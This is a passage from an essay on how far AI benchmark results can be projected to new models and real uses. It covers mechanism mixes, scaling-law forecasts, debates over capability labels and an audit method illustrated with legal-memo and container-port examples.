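Evaluators can't randomly sample models that don't exist yet, the way they can sample legal questions from a pool. Next year's models will have different designs, training data and training methods, and any of these changes can affect the mechanisms that the models learn. For example, earlier training on text affected the mechanisms learned by the Pythia models that followed swaps. Even existing models are hard to sample because, as Trott points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, researchers have no clear idea what a representative sample of language models would be.

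### When the mix of mechanisms changes

Suppose that every model in a group scores 90% on some test, using either mechanism A or mechanism B. On a new task, A-models always succeed and B-models succeed 20% of the time. If 60% of the group are A-models, the overall success rate is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%

Two years later, developers have changed their training methods, and only 20% of the models that score 90% on the test are A-models. The success rate is now

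0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%

The success rate has almost halved, although both mechanisms work exactly as before and the test scores are the same. An evaluator who knew only that 68% of the earlier models had succeeded would have had no warning of the drop.

The general formula is

P\*(success) = Σ P\*(m) × P(success | m)

where m is a mechanism and the asterisk marks the target population. For each mechanism, we multiply its share of the new models by the success rate of the old models that had it, and then add up the results.

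An evaluator has to know the new shares to use the formula. Someone who knows only how well each mechanism performs can conclude that the success rate will be between 20% and 100%. Once a few of the new models exist, researchers may be able to estimate the shares by examining those models' internals.

The formula also assumes that a mechanism succeeds as often in new models as in old ones. But the success rate can change even if the algorithm stays the same. The models that followed swaps usually became unreliable somewhere beyond their training length, so training on longer sequences would presumably let the same algorithm succeed at greater lengths.

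Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of *transportability* deals with this type of problem in general. As Reynolds describes it, researchers draw a diagram of causes and mark where the source and target populations differ. The theory then establishes when they can infer a causal effect in the target population from experiments in the source population and observations of the target.

A new training method might change how many models learn each mechanism or how well a mechanism works, and reweighting by mechanism corrects only for the first change. Similarly, suppose a drug trial in a city with mostly young residents measures the drug's effect in each age group, and doctors want to predict its average effect in an older city. If the cities differ only in their residents' ages, the doctors can reweight the results by the older city's age groups. But if people in the older city also eat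 something that weakens the drug, reweighting by age will give the wrong answer.

A new mechanism causes a different problem. Suppose that 30% of future models use mechanism C, which no tested model has, while 14% use A and 56% use B. The known mechanisms contribute

0.14 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.2 = 25.2%

The C-models could add anything from 0 to 30 points, so the success rate will be between 25.2% and 55.2%. More tests of the old models won't narrow this range, but other information could, such as evidence that developers will train the new models on this task and release only those that learn it.

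### Laws and trends

A law about a capability would apply to any model with that capability, no matter who built it or when. A trend is a regularity in what developers have produced so far. The two are easy to confuse because both can support good predictions.

Suppose the share of A-models rises from 20% to 40% to 60% over three generations. The success rate then rises by 16 points per generation, from 36% to 52% to 68%, although neither mechanism has improved. Extending this trend gives 84% for the next generation, which will be right if developers keep switching to mechanism A at the same speed. The trend reaches 100% one generation later and an impossible 116% after that.

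A trend can also continue while developers replace every mechanism. Developers try many changes and tend to keep the ones that raise scores, so scores can rise steadily even if the reason is different each time. They also have more computing power every year. According to the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, the new AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Successive models also often share data, code and other ancestry, which is another reason to expect some continuity.

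Papineau uses selection to explain why different mechanisms can have the same effect, and his explanation applies here, with developers as the selectors. It gives us much more reason to expect the next leading model to do well on the kinds of test developers care about than to expect it to respond to compression as the last one did.

### Predicting one measurement from another

Developers usually first train a language model to predict text, which is called *pretraining*. The model's average error in these predictions is its *loss*. Loss falls quite predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters, a pattern researchers describe with *scaling laws*. Developers would like similar laws for *downstream* tasks, such as answering questions, so that they could use small, cheap models to predict how a large one will perform.

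*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) looks for scaling laws in the performance of about 100 publicly available models, without training any new ones. A few underlying dimensions accounted for the models' performance, and model families seemed to differ only in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability. Ruan and colleagues could accurately predict from simpler benchmarks how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

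The study tested whether a relation between scores carries over to other models. It found that the relation held across model families from different companies, and it used no information about mechanisms. However, the study appeared in May 2024, a few months before OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so it couldn't show whether the relation would hold after that change in training.

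Later studies of the relation between loss and downstream scores had less success. In the best case, according to Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, the relation has a simple form such as

y = a × e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score on a task, x measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text, and a, b and c are constants. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed a smooth, predictable curve. On some of the others, scores got worse as the models got better at predicting text, or rose and then fell. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

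Even the choice of text for measuring x can change which models score better for a given x. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. For a given x, the RedPajama models scored better when x was measured on text from C4, but the C4 models scored better when it was measured on computer code.

They also compared two studies that used ten of the same tasks, and found that the trends differed on three. On a test of common-sense questions, for instance, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the design of the models and the number of answer choices. On another task, the trends differed because one study's models were too similar in loss for a trend to be visible.

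The 39% figure describes how well curves fit existing models, not how often forecasts about new models succeed. But a developer has little reason to extend a curve that doesn't fit the models already tested. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

Loss can predict capability more reliably when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have similar capabilities if they learned from the same pretraining data, even when they differ in size, design and tokenizer. This suggests that a change of data is more likely than a change of design to make such predictions fail. A developer who trains the next model on new data can't rely on the old relation between loss and capability without testing it again.

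Sudden jumps in performance sometimes come from a change in the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small networks that were trained to add and then tested on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, networks that differed only in their random starting conditions formed two clusters, one with high scores and one with low scores. Researchers who train only one network of each size will see a sudden jump if a small network happens to fall in the low cluster and the next larger one falls in the high cluster.

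If size makes no difference and half the networks of each size belong to the high-scoring cluster, comparing one small network with one large one will show a false breakthrough a quarter of the time and a false collapse another quarter of the time. Training several networks of each size would reveal the error. Clusters of scores don't prove that the networks use two mechanisms, but an evaluator can reweight clusters in the same way as mechanisms.

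### Predicting the next score

Two studies from 2026 had more success in predicting scores themselves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* presents a neural network trained on the records of many earlier models to predict a new model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked for families of models and tasks that were not in its training data.

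This is good evidence that a score can be projected without knowledge of mechanisms or a formula that fits every task. But the network uses part of the new model's own record, which does not exist until training begins.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) projects a limit on scores instead of a typical score. For a given amount of computing power, the method estimates the score that a chosen share of models, say 95%, will not exceed. On four benchmarks, limits were estimated from one period's *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. The share of the next period's models that stayed within these limits was within two percentage points of the chosen share, so between 93% and 97% for a 95% limit. A new kind of training or design could still raise the limit, and evaluators would notice because too many models would exceed the old one.

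The Epoch Capabilities Index has already been through one such change. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting non-reasoning models and another to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 onwards. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. Extending the first line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month, scored 162.

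Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to older results and measured how well each predicted newer ones. A fit with two separate lines did best across three measures: the index itself, a combined mathematics score, and the length of task that models can complete half the time. Several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the change of pace in April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, so the change is hard to date exactly.

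A fourth measure, WeirdML, which uses unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools. Developers had not concentrated on this kind of task in recent training, which may be why progress on it didn't speed up. The researchers might also have missed an acceleration because they had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. If the first explanation is right, the faster trend depends on which tasks developers focus on, and projecting it to neglected tasks will overestimate progress on them.

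Epoch fitted the faster line to models released up to June 2026. The line predicts a score of about 168 for 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with a 90% chance of a score between 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues call this a notable jump but only one data point. The scores are also uncertain by a few points. For example, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and by November Epoch's figure for it was 169.

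All of this tests the projection of a *score*, specifically the record score. The line predicts an arbitrary new model's score poorly. For example, Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, scored 156, about 8 points below the line.

The thirteen record-setting reasoning models are also weaker evidence that the next developer's model will fit the line than models from thirteen unrelated developers would be. Ten of them came from OpenAI and probably share much of their training. Reynolds warns against treating comparisons among related models as independent replications.

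A correct forecast of the index would still not establish how well the model performs at work, where Hong found that even the top two models fell short.

### Predicting dates

A forecast of a score can be converted into a forecast of a date, but the same error in points becomes a larger error in time when the trend is slower. Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above Epoch's trend line. At 14 points a year, it reached that score about five months early. On the older trend of 6 points a year, it would have been a year early.

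In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most people had expected progress to be too slow. This was true even of *superforecasters*, who have excellent records of predicting world events. Some of the forecasts were Todd's own:

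| What was forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

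The first three rows test projections of scores, and each can also be read as a test of when a score would be reached. Todd, for example, had not expected FrontierMath scores of 90% or more until 2030. The last row is about money, which depends on customers and prices as well as on what models can do.

Todd gives two main reasons for these mistakes. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend would continue or whether progress would return to its earlier pace, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between. The results up to then fitted both hypotheses, as with Goodman's emeralds. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, but now thinks it is more like a rise from 10% to 20%. This correction helps only with low scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

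Other forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of very rapid progress between 2025 and 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments that the scenario put a year away would take about 18 months. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%. These comparisons test how soon the predicted developments arrive, not whether models with one capability also have another.

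The largest error Todd reports was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. His forecast was less accurate because he reasonably allowed for the possibility that success on FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, would not extend to problems that need a new idea.

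## Splitting, keeping or dropping a capability label

Todd's caution about FrontierMath amounted to a suspicion that "good at mathematics" might cover two different capabilities. An evaluator who suspects this of a label could split it into narrower ones, or keep it and test how its scores relate to other measurements. More drastically, they could drop the label and find separate evidence for each prediction.

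### Splitting by mechanism

Kim wanted separate theories of pain for humans, reptiles and Martians, and neuroscientists have similarly split some of their categories. Studies of people with brain damage showed that memory for facts depends on different brain structures from memory for skills, so researchers now treat these as two kinds of memory. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, argues that there are limits to the common assumption in neuroscience that researchers must split a kind when they find that it has distinct realizers.

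Richard Boyd's influential theory of natural kinds seems to support the assumption. As Onishi and Serpico explain in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (2021), Boyd regarded a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. Members may lack a few of the properties, which suits biology, where a three-legged dog is still a dog. On the usual reading, psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if they find two mechanisms behind it, and merge major and minor depression if they find a single mechanism behind both.

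This rule works only if we can count mechanisms. Craver's *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) argues that deciding where one mechanism ends and when two are of the same type unavoidably depends in part on human conventions. Onishi and Serpico distinguish three difficulties in Craver's work, all of which arise for AI models.

An evaluator has to decide where a mechanism's boundaries are. For example, if a model adds by writing a short program and running it on another computer, that computer may or may not count as part of the model's mechanism for addition. The evaluator also has to decide how much detail to include when describing a mechanism. The two algorithms for following swaps are different mechanisms if described in detail, but the same mechanism if both are described as "combining moves in groups".

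Causes, mechanisms and effects may also not match one to one. Different causes can lead to the same disease mechanism, and a single cause can lead to several mechanisms, as in late-stage syphilis. Similarly, some GPT-2 and Pythia models learned the same algorithm for tracking swaps, while GPT-2 models trained on the same task learned different ones. Sorting these models by how developers produced them therefore gives different groups from sorting them by algorithm.

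Craver concludes that the right classification depends on what we want it for, such as preventing a disease or treating it. On this view, nature alone does not settle which kinds exist. That matters less to an evaluator, who already has a purpose and can stop splitting a capability label when further differences would not affect the outcome they want to predict.

Even so, the groups can become very small. Two models that both add by carrying, but store the carry differently, belong in the same group when predicting sums but in different groups when predicting the effects of compression. Suppose an evaluator has results for 60 models and sorts them by two algorithms, three network designs and two ways of storing a carry. That gives 12 groups averaging five models each, and five results are weak evidence about a sixth model. The evaluator must also know each model's mechanism, which outsiders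 can rarely discover for commercial models.

### Should psychologists give up "concept"?

Machery (2009), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, proposes splitting the label "concept". Psychologists use "concept of a dog" for the information about dogs that people keep in long-term memory and use by default when they classify things, draw conclusions or make analogies. Machery argues that most people have at least three such bodies of information and often use them in different mental processes. A *prototype* is statistical knowledge about typical dogs, *exemplars* are memories of particular dogs, and a *theory* is causal knowledge about dogs.

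Some experimental results are easiest to explain with prototypes, others with exemplars or theories. For example, tree experts often relied on causal theories rather than typicality when reasoning about trees. In another study, between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the example, accepted both sentences in apparently contradictory pairs such as "in a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "in a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Machery thinks they probably used a theory for one sentence and a prototype for the other.

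Prototypes, exemplars and theories are all bodies of knowledge in long-term memory, but psychologists use these features to decide what counts as a concept. Machery looks for other shared properties, ones that researchers have to discover, and finds few.

Machery argues that if a term fails to name a natural kind, scientists should presume against keeping it, but should still weigh the advantages and disadvantages before dropping it. "Concept" makes conversation easier, but it also encourages researchers to look for a single theory of things that have little in common. Machery thinks the harm is greater, and suggests that psychologists who need a general term could say "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition".

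Weiskopf, in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts* (2010), agrees that there are several types of concept but wants to keep the word. The visual system may also store prototypes, but the prototypes people think with are different because they combine freely with other concepts. A psychologist who spoke only of prototypes couldn't express that difference. Weiskopf adds that creatures with concepts are much more flexible than creatures without them, and integrate information across subjects. Löhr, in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, instead questions the definition, arguing that Machery's conclusion depends on treating concepts as stable bodies of information that don't vary with context.

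Weiskopf's reply seems a persuasive defence of having both general and specific terms. "State tracking" distinguishes models that can follow a series of swaps from models that can't, and the name of the algorithm a model uses helps predict how long a series it can follow. But Machery's worry also applies to AI. A word like "reasoning" may lead people to expect a model that wins mathematics competitions to be good at legal work too, and an evaluator who keeps the word has to check whether they are right.

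### Keeping the label in a network of relations

Some philosophers have tried to keep Boyd's clusters without the mechanisms. Onishi and Serpico report that Matthew Slater requires only that the properties stay together reliably, partly because chemical species seem to have stable properties without the kind of mechanism Boyd describes. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, describes kinds in the study of the mind as "nodes in causal networks". Onishi and Serpico think that Slater's account leaves out underlying processes that some scientific inferences rely on, and that Khalidi's account still depends partly on the investigator's interests.

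In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a related idea for testing people. A *construct* is a theoretical attribute, such as reasoning ability, that nobody can observe directly. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of expected relations to other constructs and to things we can observe. Researchers then check whether test scores show those relations.

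Timo Freiesleben recommends this approach for language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* and compares it with two rivals. In Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for now. Researchers have found internal components related to Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to conclude that no benchmark measures reasoning in a model, since the word can still be useful.

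The other rival is the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this account leaves the meaning of "reasoning" largely unspecified. He notes that Kane himself thought claims about theoretical constructs usually need support from a nomological network.

Freiesleben suggests starting with the *Cattell–Horn–Carroll* (CHC) model of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and broad capabilities above them, such as reasoning and working memory. A general factor at the top accounts for the correlations between the capabilities. Researchers would write a benchmark for each task and check that it represents the task, agrees with independently written benchmarks and predicts any practical outcome they want to use it to predict.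 They would then combine the relevant tasks into a reasoning score. Across many models, this score should rise with working memory but be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

Kim would presumably be suspicious of this starting point, because the relations in the CHC model come from studies of people. Assuming that they hold for language models is like assuming that Martians become anxious when pain comes at random intervals. Freiesleben calls the transfer "a non-trivial assumption", but defends it because researchers need a mature theory to begin with, and because people will interpret "reasoning" in models as they do in each other anyway. He expects that researchers may have to revise the network for models.

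Freiesleben warns that people who hear that a model can reason will draw broad conclusions about what else it can do. This also counts against the proposal, because if those conclusions are false for models, keeping the word's human meaning makes people more likely to draw them. But Kim's argument only rules out relying on the CHC relations before anyone has tested them on models, and gives no reason not to test them.

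The evidence so far suggests that some of the relations don't transfer. Freiesleben cites studies in which language models do very well on reasoning and badly on working memory, though the two are correlated in people. Processing speed, another capability in the CHC model, may not even mean the same thing for models as for people. Jo and Wilson point out that a person's response time reflects things like effort and deliberation, whereas a model's often depends mostly on its hardware and network delays. The amount of computation a model uses might be a better substitute, but prompts and developers' choices affect that too.

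Reynolds reports that Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor across 591 models and 12 tests, but could not interpret the four narrower factors beneath it. Reynolds also cites Krakauer, who found that the main pattern of variation on four benchmarks accounted for 92% of the differences between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models appeared. Krakauer calls this analysis preliminary, and it covers very few benchmarks. If the finding is right, a network tested on one generation of models may not fit the next.

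Even a network that fits can give bad predictions. Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological tests designed for people. The tests correlated with each other much as theory predicts; sexism and racism scores, for example, correlated at 0.47. But the models' rankings by test score didn't match their rankings by behaviour on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings were negatively correlated. The tests measure attitudes, not capabilities, so this evidence is indirect. Applying Freiesleben's own requirement that scores predict practical outcomes would have exposed the problem, but checking correlations between the tests would not.

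When scores conflict with the network, researchers have to decide whether the benchmarks or the network is wrong. Freiesleben thinks they should usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for designing them are still immature. This seems risky when the network was developed for people, because researchers could keep rewriting their working-memory tests until the human pattern appeared, even if models don't have it. It would be safer to write two working-memory tests independently. If their scores agree with each other but not with the network, the network is more likely to be wrong than the tests.

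### Justifying each prediction separately

Reynolds applies the term "projectible" to specific inferences, each from particular results to particular unobserved cases under stated conditions. A benchmark's scores support some predictions much better than others, and calling the benchmark itself "projectible" would hide this. Reynolds doesn't try to establish what "reasoning" means or whether a model has it.

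People who apply benchmark results usually need several inferences in a row, and Reynolds argues that good evidence for each doesn't guarantee good evidence for the whole. If Warr(C) means that there is enough evidence for an inference C, then

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ and then C₂, and the crossed arrow means "does not imply".

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant texts and, in a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product built on the model. The memos could still be unreliable after review. If the product fails to find an important case for 20% of requests, lawyers who check only the citations on the page won't notice, and a fifth of the final memos will be seriously defective even though both results are correct.

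Something similar has happened with commercial legal-research tools. Companies advertised them as free of *hallucinations* (false or unsupported statements) because they relied on trusted legal databases. In 2025, Magesh and colleagues found that two such tools each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

To detect gaps like these, Reynolds proposes an audit that describes both ends of every inference in five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Reynolds's main example is an invented employment-law group in Ontario that is considering a product for drafting memos. A developer's benchmark and the group's proposed use both involve "legal tasks", but they differ in every field:

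| Field | Developer's benchmark | Group's proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A base model | A product built on the model, plus a reviewing lawyer |
| Population | Questions written under the benchmark's rules | Two types of client request in Ontario employment law |
| Conditions | Each question comes with the relevant texts | The product searches the group's legal database |
| Outcome | Whether the answer is correct | Whether the final memo has a serious defect |
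| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Each mismatch shows where the group needs more evidence. But two studies can match in all five fields and still not be suitable to combine. Suppose a weak system produces 40 defective drafts in 100 requests, all with invented citations, and a strong system produces 10 in 100, all omitting an important case. Reviewers catch every invented citation but only half of the omissions, so they catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. If we apply that rate to each system, we predict that reviewers will miss four defective drafts from the weak system and one from the strong system. They actually miss none from the weak system and five from the strong one. Like "jade", "defective draft" covers two different things, and here the two respond differently to review.

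### The legal example

The group wants to use the product for two questions: whether an employment termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should have received. It collects 200 recent requests of each type. Before the product runs, two lawyers list the legal authorities each memo must cite. The product then drafts each memo twice, once normally and once after someone adds similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Lawyers review the drafts, and other people score them before and after review. A memo has a serious defect if it omits a required authority, cites a source nobody can find, or cites a passage that doesn't support its claim.

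The group will accept serious defects in up to 3% of final memos. It will count a use as *supported* if the results show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%, and no final memo cites something nobody can find. A use is *defeated* if the results show with the same confidence that the rate is above 3%, or if such a citation remains. Anything else is *unresolved*. Reynolds made up these results to illustrate the method:

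| Use | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice periods | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Notice periods, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |
| Either type, with a later version of the product | Not tested | Not tested | Unresolved |

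The second row is unresolved because two defects in 200 memos are compatible with a true defect rate of up to 3.11%. The group could resolve it by testing more memos of this kind, but not by adding results from normal searches.

An overall defect rate would have been misleading. With normal searches, 19 of the 400 final memos had defects, or 4.75%, which might have led the group to reject the product even for termination clauses. If nine in ten of its requests were about termination clauses, the expected overall rate would be

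0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.35%

This is comfortably below 3%, although the product would still be failing on notice periods.

The example also shows why evidence about how well lawyers' review works for one type of request may not apply to the other. After review, 1 of the 38 defective termination-clause drafts was still defective, compared with 18 of the 52 defective notice-period drafts.

The group's study tested only one product, so it doesn't show whether the developer's benchmark predicts anything about legal work. Reynolds says direct evidence has replaced the inference from the benchmark. The group can approve the product for termination clauses without deciding whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning. It also has to consider matters the test can't resolve, such as confidentiality and the lawyers' time.

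Reynolds's approach is expensive, though a group could run a smaller study to approve a narrower use. Evaluators can also rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes, and writing down the claim before the test only partly prevents this. Reynolds acknowledges a more basic limitation, which is that the audit doesn't identify which differences might matter. The lawyers added irrelevant cases because they suspected these might mislead the product. Research on mechanisms can suggest other differences to test, so it remains useful even when evaluators drop a label from the argument.

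### One model at a container port

Suppose a port wants a small language model to track the order of five containers through sequences of 50 moves. A supplier offers a model with a perfect score for "state tracking" on sequences of 25 moves, and plans to release an updated version in three months. Should the port approve the model for the next six months?

Someone who splits labels by mechanism would examine the model's internals first. Of the five GPT-2 models that were perfect at 25 moves, only the two with the associative algorithm managed 50, so the port should reject a model with the parity-associative algorithm. But five models are weak evidence, and the supplier might not let anyone inspect its model.

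Under Freiesleben's approach, the port would question the score. If every model on offer is perfect at 25 moves, the score can't be used to tell which ones will do well at the port. A better measure might be the longest series of moves that a model can follow reliably. Researchers would have to check, across many models, that this measure predicts errors in real work. That is a lot of effort for one purchase, but other customers could use the results too.

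Following Reynolds, the port would test the model on a random sample of its own series of 50 moves. If the model got 300 in a row right, the port could be 95% confident that its error rate on that kind of work was below 1%, whichever algorithm the model used.

The advice conflicts if a parity-associative model passes all 300 tests. The port should then trust the tests, because they test this model on this work, whereas the evidence against it comes from three other models. Knowing the algorithm could still help, because models of this type abruptly lost track of the exact order beyond a certain length. The port therefore shouldn't assume that a model that succeeds at 50 moves will also succeed at 60.

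The updated version is a harder case, and Reynolds would treat its performance as unresolved until someone tests it. If the port has to commit before the update exists, it could look at how well the better measure predicted errors in earlier versions, but the update might break that pattern. It would be safer to sign a contract that lets the port keep the old version until the new one passes the same 300 tests.
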